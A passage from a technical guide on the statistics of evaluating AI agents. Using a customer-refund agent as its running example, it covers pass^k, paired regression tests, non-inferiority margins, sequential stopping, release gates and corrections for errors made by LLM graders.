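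For the refund agent, pass^k is the chance that it correctly refuses a persistent customer in all k conversations. It refuses the customer with the claimed promise 70% of the time, so if that customer starts five fresh conversations, it refuses in all five only 17% of the time. But pass^k is little help in predicting how an agent will handle a customer with five different requests. If the two agents in the table faced five tasks drawn independently from a large population with the same pattern of success rates, each would complete all five 33% of the time.

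A team does not know p, and using the observed success rate in its place gives biased estimates. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, so pass^2 is 25%, and the team runs two trials. Squaring the observed rate gives 0 after no successes, 25% after one and 100% after two. One success is twice as likely as either of the other outcomes, so the average estimate is 37.5%, which is too high. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that the same substitution consistently underestimates pass@k.

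The unbiased estimators use the number of successes, c, in R trials:

pass@k = 1 − C(R − c, k) / C(R, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(R, k)

C(R, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the R trials, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the c successful ones. The estimate of pass^k is therefore the share of sets of k trials in which every trial succeeded. With eight successes in ten trials, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. The estimate is averaged over tasks, as in the definition. k cannot exceed R.

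With few trials, the estimate for a single task is crude. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business software, runs each task five times and reports pass^5, so each task counts as 1 if all five runs succeed and 0 otherwise. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs each of its 507 business tasks 20 times, which allows finer estimates and larger values of k in pass^k.

The trials also have to start from the same state, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If the refund agent wrongly refunds an order in the first trial and nobody resets the test database, it may refuse to in the second trial simply because the order has already been refunded.

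### How consistent are current agents?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA's 165 validation tasks and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They left out the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

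Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes half the time scores 0. Consistency was low across the models, so pass@k and pass^k were far apart. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order.

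Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness (for example, to reworded instructions) and predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) into one score. The score rose only slightly over 24 months, much more slowly than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

The consistency part of this finding needs careful interpretation because an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, while a better version that solves each task half the time has a consistency of zero. Some models scored higher for consistency on GAIA's harder tasks, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to consistent failure. Using five runs also inflates the score somewhat, since an agent with a 50% chance on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

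Rabanser and colleagues argue that more capable models would solve the problem only if their accuracy were close to perfect. The arithmetic supports this, since an average success rate of 99% guarantees a pass^5 of at least 95%, but at 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%. They conclude that the required reliability depends on how the agent is used. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

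The same research group asked NIST to change its draft guide to benchmark testing. The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The draft's approach is reasonable for estimating an average, and one trial on each of many items may well be the best use of the money. But the researchers are right when the goal is to measure consistency, because a single trial per item gives no information about it.

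Developers already average some published results over repeated trials. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, reports scores averaged over five trials unless it notes otherwise, while the figures for competitors come from those companies' own cards.

Fable 5 scored 95% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. If that average covers five trials per task, 125 of the 2,500 trials failed. Pass^5, the share of tasks passed in all five trials, would be 95% if 25 tasks failed every time, but 75% if 125 tasks failed once each. A customer who needs the same kind of job done every day would want to know which happened, but can't tell from the average alone.

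## How can a team tell whether a new version is worse?

The refund team edits the agent's prompt and wants to know whether the edit made the agent worse. It runs the old version on 1,000 randomly chosen out-of-policy requests and the new version on another 1,000. The old version fails 50 times (5.0%) and the new one 75 times (7.5%). Wilson's formula gives 95% confidence intervals of 3.8% to 6.5% for the old version and 6.0% to 9.3% for the new one. Because the intervals overlap, many people would conclude that the difference may well be due to chance.

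The overlap is a poor guide, because it takes two unlucky errors at once to explain it away: the old version's estimate has to be too low and the new version's too high. The team should compute one interval for the difference instead. For two independent samples, Miller gives the standard error as

SE_diff = √( SE_old² + SE_new² )

The standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, so the confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 4.6 points. Because the interval excludes zero, the new version is probably worse.

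If the two versions' scores have equal standard errors, their separate 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than 3.92 standard errors. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the scores differ by more than 2.77 standard errors. A team that waits for the separate intervals to stop overlapping is therefore testing at the 0.6% level instead of the 5% level, and will miss many real regressions.

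### Running both versions on the same requests

In that test, one version may have drawn more of the hard requests by luck. The team can remove this luck by running both versions on the same requests and analysing the difference on each one. If r is the correlation between the two versions' scores across items, Miller's formula for the paired standard error is

SE_diff = √( SE_old² + SE_new² − 2 × r × SE_old × SE_new )

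The two versions' scores are correlated because some items are harder for both. Pairing does not cancel the randomness within each trial, which is separate for each version. When the new version differs little from the old one and each item gets one trial, r is roughly the intraclass correlation. At the median of 0.74 that Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems, pairing would cut the variance of the difference by about three quarters, the same reduction as using almost four times as many items. On the refund team's original 50 items, where the correlation is 0.20, pairing would cut the variance by only a fifth.

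With one pass-or-fail trial per version, all the information fits in a small table. Suppose the team runs both versions on 500 requests:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 450 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 15 |

Of 500 requests, the old version fails 25 (5%) and the new one fails 40 (8%). The 465 requests that both pass or both fail don't help to decide which version is better. In 25 of the other 35, the new version fails and the old one passes. If the versions were equally good, each of these 35 results would be like a coin toss, and 35 tosses give 25 or more heads only 0.8% of the time.

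This is a one-sided, exact form of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. To get an interval as well, let b be the number of items that only the new version fails and c the number that only the old version fails, out of n:

difference = (b − c) / n

SE_diff = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The difference is 3.0 points, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 5.3. If the team had wrongly treated the two sets of results as independent, the interval would have run from −0.05 to 6.05 and included zero. If the team runs several trials per item, it can average each version's scores on each item and apply Miller's method to the differences between those averages.

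In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used the exact test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it less accurate. They first ran an unchanged Llama-3.1 8B model twice on 25,282 benchmark questions. The score changed on 1.3% of the questions, but the changes went in both directions and accuracy moved by 0.02 points. Different hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8% of the scores, and the test correctly detected no degradation.

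Kübler and colleagues also tested compressed versions of models. Using 8-bit numbers for one model's attention calculations and stored context lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points. A rule of thumb that ignores drops below two points would have missed this. On a paired test, which compares both versions on the same questions, a drop that large would occur by chance only about twice in 100,000 comparisons if compression had no effect. They calculate that ignoring the pairing would typically overstate the uncertainty in such comparisons by a factor of about 2.2. A 4-bit version of a larger model lost 39 points, which led them to suspect a bug in the serving software.

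They also suggest dropping questions whose score is unlikely to change. On one benchmark of 12,032 questions, the original model got the same result on 5,604 of them in ten slightly randomised runs. Removing those left just over half the questions but kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the original and two compressed models. This makes sense for someone who checks many compressed copies of one model. It is riskier for the refund team, because a new prompt could break the requests that the old version always handled correctly.

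### How small a difference can the test detect?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. For two independent samples, a two-sided 5% level and 80% power, the number of trials per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 8%, the team needs

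n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

trials of each version, on separate requests. Smaller differences quickly become expensive. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430 trials per version, but telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,100. With only 50 trials per version, the team would notice a rise from 5% to 8% less than one time in ten.

In a paired test, the team runs each request once with both versions, and the share of requests on which the versions disagree replaces the expression in square brackets. If that share is 7%, as in the table above, it needs about 610 requests. The team can't know the share in advance, so it has to estimate it from a pilot or an earlier release.

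A weak test also exaggerates the differences it finds. With 200 trials per version, a true rise from 5% to 8% is statistically significant only if the observed rise is at least 4.8 points, so every significant result overstates the three-point rise by more than half. Jarmak describes an extreme case from a home-made test of coding agents. After a single run, one configuration led another by 0.054, largely because of a 0.300 lead on one task. After three runs each, the overall lead was 0.0035, with an interval that included zero, and the lead on that task had disappeared.

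Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many full runs of SWE-bench Verified an agent needs. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. Both figures follow from the same kind of formula:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 2² ≈ 9

Nine runs of 500 tasks give each agent 4,500 trials. These figures cover variation between runs on the same tasks, from sources such as sampling, serving and tool behaviour, but not variation from the choice of tasks.

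### Showing that a version is no worse

Suppose the old version fails two of 50 requests and the new one fails four of another 50. The difference is not statistically significant, but its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −5 to +13 points, so the new version's failure rate could plausibly be 5 points lower or 13 points higher. A team that releases whenever it finds no significant difference can approve almost any version by running too few tests to detect one.

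Medical researchers have a test for this situation. When they want to show that a cheaper drug is not meaningfully worse than the standard one, they run a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin, M, the largest loss they would accept. The burden of proof then reverses: they assume that the new drug is worse by at least M until the data rule it out. For the refund agent, the steps are:

1. Fix M before seeing any results.
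2. Estimate the difference in failure rates, new minus old.
3. Compute the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the difference plus 1.645 standard errors.
4. Conclude that the new version is acceptable only if this bound is below M.

With few trials the upper bound is high, so a small test can no longer win approval by its weakness.

The margin depends on what failures cost. If the shop receives 20,000 out-of-policy requests a year and the average refund is $40, a two-point rise in the failure rate costs $16,000 a year. Suppose the shop accepts that in return for the new prompt's faster, friendlier replies. If both versions really fail 5% of the time, the team needs about 1,470 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing that the new version is less than two points worse. If it instead runs both versions on the same requests, and their results differ on 5% of them, it needs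 about 770 requests. Halving the margin to one point would quadruple both numbers.

A team that chooses the margin after seeing the results can always choose one that lets the release through, so passing the test doesn't show that the new version is acceptable.

### Looking at the results early

Tests take hours or days, and people look at the results as they come in. Suppose the team checks five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level. If the versions are equally good, the team will still find a "significant" difference about 14% of the time. Each look adds to the risk of a false alarm, although by less than a fresh test would, because the looks share data. As the number of looks grows, that risk approaches 100%.

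If a team knows how many times it will check the results, it can use a stricter significance level at each check. For five equally spaced checks, a level of about 1.6% each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a look after every trial. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the new version fails 5% of the time and that it fails 8% of the time. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each failure is 8/5 times as likely under the second hypothesis, so the team multiplies the ratio by 1.6. After each pass it multiplies by 0.92/0.95, or 0.968. To keep false alarms near 5% and missed regressions near 20%, it stops in one of two cases:

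- The ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, and the team concludes that the rate is 8%.
- The ratio falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21, and the team concludes that the rate is 5%.

This takes about 190 trials on average if the true rate is 5% and 240 if it is 8%, compared with about 380 for a test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates. Individual tests can run much longer, particularly if the true rate is between 5% and 8%. The test compares the new version with fixed rates, so it doesn't account for any uncertainty about the old version's rate.

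Sometimes the team wants an interval it can check at any time. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only if the number of trials is fixed beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. The team can therefore stop after any trial, for any reason.

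A team can build such a sequence by betting against each candidate failure rate. To test a candidate of 5%, it starts with a stake of $1. Each failure triples the stake, and each pass multiplies it by 0.895. If the true rate is 5%, the game is fair, since the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1. The chance that a fair game ever turns $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, so the team rejects the candidate when the stake reaches $20. The candidates it has not rejected form the current interval. If the true rate is 15%, the stake against 5% typically reaches $20 after about 45 trials.

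Hsu and Shekhar also tried using older models' results to choose the most informative questions. Choosing questions at random, which is simpler, sometimes worked better.

Being able to stop at any time requires a wider interval at any one time. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), which applies the idea to leaderboards, found the extra width small at a look planned in advance. Much of the saving from stopping early comes from cases where the differences between models are large. Using results for 395 models on the benchmark MMLU, the method needed 6.2% of the full evaluation to identify the top three. It needed 31% when only the twenty highest-scoring models were compared. A team can likewise expect to catch a disastrous prompt early, but to need most of its planned evaluation to detect one that is only slightly worse.

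*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that stops testing when the interval is narrow enough. A posterior distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so the stopping rule does not change it. This does not guarantee that false alarms stay at 5% over many tests, and a team that wants that guarantee should use a confidence sequence. The method also requires that the items run in random order and that the model stay the same during the test. If the team runs the easy requests first, any sequential method may stop before it reaches the hard ones.

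### Several metrics at once

The refund team also cares about politeness, speed, privacy and whether the agent wrongly refuses valid refunds. If it checks ten independent metrics at the 5% level and holds the release whenever one looks significantly worse, it will hold a harmless version about 40% of the time. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest, divides the level by the number of metrics, so each of the ten is tested at 0.5%. Holm's correction limits the risk of a false alarm to the same level and detects more real declines. The team sorts the ten p-values (the probabilities of results at least this bad if nothing had changed) and compares the smallest with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

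If a release must pass non-inferiority tests on all ten metrics, each at the 5% level, a version that is unacceptable on any one of them has at most a 5% chance of getting through, even without a correction for multiple tests. The problem is instead that good versions often fail. If each test has 80% power and the metrics are independent, an unchanged version passes all ten only 11% of the time. The team should therefore choose two or three metrics that can block a release, run enough trials on those, and use the rest for diagnosis.

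When several benchmarks measure the same kind of harm, the team can combine them in one of three ways compared by Kübler and colleagues. Pooling all the disagreements works best if the decline is spread across benchmarks, and testing the largest standardised drop works best if it is confined to one. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, is a compromise. Kübler and colleagues raise an alarm if any of the three tests is significant. This could in principle triple the rate of false alarms, although it rose by less in their simulations.

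A team may also check results repeatedly while making many comparisons. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) presents a method that limits the chance of making any false claim across all the comparisons on a leaderboard, however often someone checks it.

### A release gate for the refund agent

With these methods, the team can write its whole decision down before the test:

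1. Fix both configurations, the grader and a margin of two points. Draw 1,500 out-of-policy requests at random from recent conversations, none of which anyone has used for tuning.
2. Run both versions once on the first 750, in mixed order, and count b (only the new version fails) and c (only the old version fails).
3. Compute the difference and its standard error from the paired formulas, then a lower and an upper bound, 1.96 standard errors to either side.
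4. **Release** if the upper bound is below two points.
5. **Hold** if the upper bound is two points or more and the lower bound is above zero.
6. **Test further** in any other case: run the remaining 750 requests and apply steps 3 to 5 to all 1,500. If the result is still unclear, hold.

Three possible results of the first stage show how it works:

| b | c | Difference | Bounds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
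| 14 | 16 | −0.3 points | −1.7 to 1.2 | Release |
| 24 | 18 | +0.8 points | −0.9 to 2.5 | Test further |
| 40 | 15 | +3.3 points | 1.4 to 5.3 | Hold |

A multiplier of 1.96 leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the interval. Because the team checks the results twice, it has at most about a 5% chance of releasing a version that is two points worse. If the versions are equally good and their results differ on 5% of requests, the team will release the new one after the first stage about 69% of the time, and by the end of the second about 93% of the time.

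The bounds come from the normal approximation, which can be inaccurate when the versions disagree on only a few requests. In that case, the team should use a score interval for paired data, the counterpart of Wilson's interval for a single proportion.

Because this rule allows a margin, the team will sometimes release a version that is slightly worse, and these small losses add up. Five successive releases that each add one point would double a failure rate of 5%. The team should therefore set an absolute limit as well, for example that the upper bound on the new version's own failure rate must be below 8%. For some failures, such as showing one customer another's address, a single confirmed case should be enough to hold the release.

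### AgentAssay

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, from March 2026, automates this kind of gate and works with the Python testing tool pytest. For a test against a fixed threshold, it computes a Wilson interval for the pass rate. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that passes 90% of its trials needs about 200 trials to get a pass.

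To compare versions, AgentAssay reports a regression if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen size, δ. It reports a pass if the drop is not significant and the test had enough power to detect δ. The pass rule is similar to a non-inferiority test, and is reasonable if the team calculates the power before it sees the results. Any failed scenario blocks the deployment, and any inconclusive one sends the decision to a person. With many scenarios, that person will have a lot to review, because even a good version will rarely pass all of them, as with a large suite of live fixtures.

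When the true drop is exactly δ, AgentAssay has about a 50% chance of detecting it, however many trials the team runs. This is because the observed drop is smaller than δ about half the time, and AgentAssay then does not report a regression. Bhardwaj incorrectly states that the comparison detects such a drop with the planned power, for example 90%. Most of the missed cases would come out as inconclusive, so a person would still see them. But a team that wants to block drops of ten points automatically should set δ well below ten.

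Some of the sample sizes are also too low. By Bhardwaj's formula, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with 90% power takes about 215 trials per version, but the cost estimates are based on 100. A worked example of the sequential test gives an average of 34 trials for an agent that has fallen to 80%, but the formula gives about 54.

The reported 78% reduction in trials comes from an experiment with four models and three kinds of task, in which the sequential test stopped after 22 trials on average instead of 100. But every agent passed every trial. An unbroken series of passes lets the test accept an agent as early as possible, so 78% is close to a best case. An agent with a pass rate near the threshold would need many more trials.

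Since no pass rate fell, the experiment could not show whether AgentAssay catches regressions. Bhardwaj says tests with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation. The experiment did test behavioural fingerprints, which summarise each trial by features such as the tools used, the number of steps and the length of the output. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail results detected none. However, a new version can have a different fingerprint without being worse, for example if it writes shorter refusals.

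Bhardwaj acknowledges that a regression test needs live trials of the new version. The largest claimed saving, 100%, therefore doesn't apply to such tests, because it comes from analysing recorded conversations instead of running the agent. Reusing recent results for the old version can still halve the cost.

All of AgentAssay's guarantees assume that trials are independent and have the same chance of success. Bhardwaj lists ways these assumptions can fail: a provider may return cached answers, slow responses may affect some trials more than others, and the provider may update the model during the test. Cached answers, like trials with a fixed seed, are copies of a single trial.

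### Writing the plan down first

A release gate works only if the team is willing to follow it. When a release is late and the result is inconclusive, someone will suggest leaving out the requests that timed out, or counting a vague refusal as a pass. Such choices may be defensible, but a team that makes them after seeing the results will tend to favour the release.

Researchers in medicine and psychology preregister studies by recording their methods and planned analysis before collecting data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes the same for AI evaluations. Under its protocol, evaluators set out the goals of the evaluation, then its design, then a project plan, which they register before running anything. They may change the plan later, but they document each change and the reason for it, so readers can see which decisions came before the results.

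Carro and colleagues point out that developers have a strong incentive to select flattering benchmarks, comparisons and metrics, and that the system cards of leading AI companies contain little justification for the choice of tests. They consider the protocol particularly useful for small and medium-sized teams that build existing models into new products. A dated file in the code repository would provide most of what the refund team needs. It should list the six steps of the gate, the rule for timeouts and who can approve an exception.

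Official guidance calls for careful evaluation but leaves evaluators to choose numbers such as the margin. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for companies that develop general-purpose models. According to Carro and colleagues, signatories must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the systemic risk in question and draw on independent information when designing them. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter calls for internal validity (the test measures what it should), external validity (the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. The code is not intended for businesses that rent a model, but these three requirements fit their problem well.

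In the United States, NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 is closer to the shop's situation. It is also voluntary and is written mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. The draft recommends practices for defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, for running the evaluation, and for analysing and reporting the results. NIST cautions that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. For instance, a paired test on refund requests would not measure whether customers find the agent's refusals insulting.

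### Is it worth the money?

Thousands of trials before each release may be more than most teams can afford. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that repeated runs are a burden, especially for universities, but argue that badly informed decisions cost more in the long run. Whether that is true depends on the product, and a team can work it out for its own.

The refund gate uses at most 3,000 trials, 1,500 for each version. At three cents per trial, the average in Bhardwaj's experiments, the test costs at most $90, which is worth paying to protect against a loss of more than $16,000 a year. At $5 per trial, the same test costs up to $15,000, nearly as much as a year of those losses. A margin of four points would then be more sensible, since it needs only about a quarter of the trials.

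Teams can also run fixtures and a small live sample after each change, and save the full paired test for versions they intend to release. Pairing, early stopping and reusing recent results for the old version further reduce the number of runs needed.

If the shop can't afford even the cheapest adequate test, a smaller one will usually be inconclusive. Jarmak advises giving no verdict when a test is too weak to detect the difference that matters. The shop can still release the new version, perhaps with a cap on the refunds the agent may grant without a person's approval, but it should record that it did so without knowing whether the new version is worse.

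## What if the grader makes mistakes?

The release gate treats every grader verdict as correct. Suppose the refund team's grader is a language model that reads each conversation and flags it if the agent sent or promised a refund against the shop's policy. The team runs the agent once on each of 5,000 randomly chosen out-of-policy requests, and the grader flags 450 of them, or 9%. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 8.2% to 9.8%. But the agent failed only 235 times, or 4.7%. The grader missed 23 of these failures and flagged 238 conversations in which the agent followed the policy.

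With 50,000 trials, the interval would shrink to between 8.8% and 9.3%, but it would still be centered on the wrong number. More trials reduce the effect of chance, but the grader still makes the same mistakes at the same rates.

### From the flagged rate to the failure rate

The detection rate, d, is the probability that the grader flags a trial that really failed. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it flags a trial that really passed. If the true failure rate is p, the flagged rate is

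q = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

The refund team's grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes, so the measured failure rate of 9% corrects to (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 4.7%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also make these two kinds of error.

False alarms matter more as the agent improves. If an agent fails 1% of the time, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes would flag 5.85% of trials, 0.9% correctly and 4.95% wrongly. About 85% of its flags would be false. Even a perfect agent would have a flagged rate of 5%. If the agent fails more than a third of the time, missed failures outnumber false alarms, so the flagged rate is lower than the true failure rate.

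### Uncertainty in the grader's own error rates

To estimate d and f, the team needs people to label some conversations that the grader has also judged. If they find m₁ failures and m₀ passes, and the grader judges n trials in all, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

SE = √( q(1 − q)/n + p² d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ ) / (d − f)

If the team knew the grader's error rates exactly, its interval would run from 3.8% to 5.6%. If it estimates them from 200 labelled conversations (10 failures and 190 passes), the interval runs from 1.0% to 8.4%. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating the false-alarm rate. Even an unlimited number of graded trials would reduce the margin of error only from 3.7 to 3.6 percentage points.

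Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, used simulations to test confidence intervals with and without a correction for grader errors. Their simulated grader accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of wrong ones. In each run, it judged 1,000 answers, and they used 200 labels to estimate its errors. They did 10,000 runs at each of 21 values of true accuracy. At all but a few of these values, the uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

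The correction can be large. In MM-ToolSandBox, the benchmark for agents that work from images, Ma and colleagues had three experts label 100 recorded conversations. The grader, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, failed 54 of the 56 conversations that a majority of the experts had failed, but also 12 of the 44 that a majority had passed. If the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model, the correction raises the top score from 48.8% to about 65%, with an interval of roughly 50% to 81%. Ma and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound.

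All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. But the three experts agreed with one another on only 89% of conversations on average, and if people overlook a kind of failure, the corrections won't account for it.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to label 200 conversations anyway, the team could ignore the grader and use only those labels. That would give a margin of 2.9 points, which is narrower than the 3.7 from the correction formula. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone did better on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. None of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat those labels, though one grader was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

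Prediction-powered inference uses both sources. It starts with the grader's average over many trials and corrects it by the average difference between people and grader on the labelled ones:

estimate = grader's rate on all trials + (human rate − grader's rate on labelled trials)

Suppose people find 10 failures among the 200 labelled conversations (5.0%), and the grader flags 19 of the same 200 (9.5%). The estimate is 9.0% + (5.0% − 9.5%), or 4.5%.

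A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and gives the grader a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on unlabelled trials − grader's rate on labelled trials)

The labelled conversations happened to draw slightly more flags than the rest, which suggests that they were slightly worse than average. PPI++ adjusts the human rate for this. The data determine λ, which is close to 0 for a useless grader. Here it is about 0.45, and the estimate is 4.8%. The approximate margins for the refund team are:

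| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 points |
| 200 human labels alone | ±2.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.3 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the correction formula, and that PPI++ is the most precise of the three for pass-or-fail results. The paper tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the correction formula. In some cases, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true result. People's preferences are hard to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human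 choices in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels such a combination is worth:

N_eff = N_lab / ( 1 − ρ² (1 − N_lab/N) )

N_lab is the number of labelled trials, N is the total number of trials, and ρ is the correlation between human and grader verdicts. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2 not worth using. The refund team's grader has a ρ² of 0.40, so the team's 200 labels give as much precision as about 320 would without the grader. If the agent failed only 1% of the time, the same grader would have a ρ² of 0.13, and the 200 labels would be equivalent to only about 230.

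Arawjo also advises collecting at least 30 labels for each system compared. Thirty is too few when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 4.7%, a random sample of 30 conversations contains no failures about a quarter of the time.

The team has to choose at random which conversations people label. If people check only the flagged ones, they will find the false alarms but none of the missed failures. Prediction-powered inference also gives a wrong estimate when the labelled set has too many failures. If half the labelled conversations were failures, the grader would flag 47.5% of them, and the estimate would be 9% + (50% − 47.5%), or 11.5%. The correction formula would still give 4.7%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it, but it works only if the grader's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled conversations.

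For a release decision, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the limit instead of the result. If the shop requires a failure rate below 8%, the flagged rate has to be below 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.08, or 11.8%. Allowing for the uncertainty from 200 labels lowers that limit to about 9%, which makes the agent a borderline case. With PPI++, the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is about 6.7%, so the agent passes. In the paper's experiments, methods based on prediction-powered inference also usually approved more of the good systems, while all the methods kept wrongful approvals close to 5%.

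### When the grader treats two versions differently

Grading errors may not cancel out when the team compares two versions. Suppose the new version fails exactly as often as the old one, but its longer apologies raise the grader's false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%. The flagged rate then rises from 9.0% to 11.9%. If the team uses the old error rates to correct both results, the new version appears to fail 8.1% of the time, 3.4 points more than the old one, which would be enough to block the release.

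Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Results for the two graders were:

| Method | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
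| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its intervals excluded zero, so the wrong answer looked certain. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but greatly overstated its size. With a grader this poor, the team should find a better one or rely on human grading.

A grader that agrees well with people overall can still produce a false finding. Arawjo had six models score 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. On a labelled sample, the panel's agreement with trained raters was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a level researchers conventionally call "substantial". The panel's scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. With prediction-powered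 inference, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

The refund team should therefore have people label a random sample of each version's conversations. For a paired comparison, the labelers should see both versions' conversations for the same requests, without knowing which version produced which.

### Grading the same conversations again

A grader that uses a language model can give different verdicts on the same conversation. To separate this variation from the agent's, the team can save the conversations and grade them again without rerunning the agent. When Ma and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, the standard deviation of the score was 0.95 points, compared with 1.21 points when they repeated the whole test. By these figures, grading accounts for about 60% of the variance (0.95² / 1.21²), but their results for Kimi 2.6 showed that three repeats are too few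 to separate the two sources reliably.

Comparing individual verdicts is more informative than comparing three overall scores. If two gradings disagree on a share s of N conversations, the grader adds a standard deviation of about √(s / 2N) to the score. With 258 scenarios and disagreement on 4% of them, that is about 0.9 points.

Repeated grading also shows which errors the team can remove by voting. If a 5% false-alarm rate comes from independent errors, taking the majority of three gradings reduces it to 0.7%, but voting doesn't help if the grader misreads the same 5% of conversations every time.

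### Tuning and freezing the grader

The team will probably improve its grader by reading cases where the grader and people disagree, then editing the rubric, the written criteria for a pass. The conversations it uses for this are the grader's development set. To measure d and f, it needs a holdout of separate labelled conversations. Suppose ten rubrics all agree with people 85% of the time, and the team tries each on the same 100 labels. If the rubrics' errors are unrelated, the best one will appear to agree about 90% of the time by luck. A correction based on those labels would understate the grader's errors. Arawjo counts even informal changes as tuning, such as adjusting the prompt after looking at a few disagreements. Feng and colleagues also require separate data for choosing between graders.

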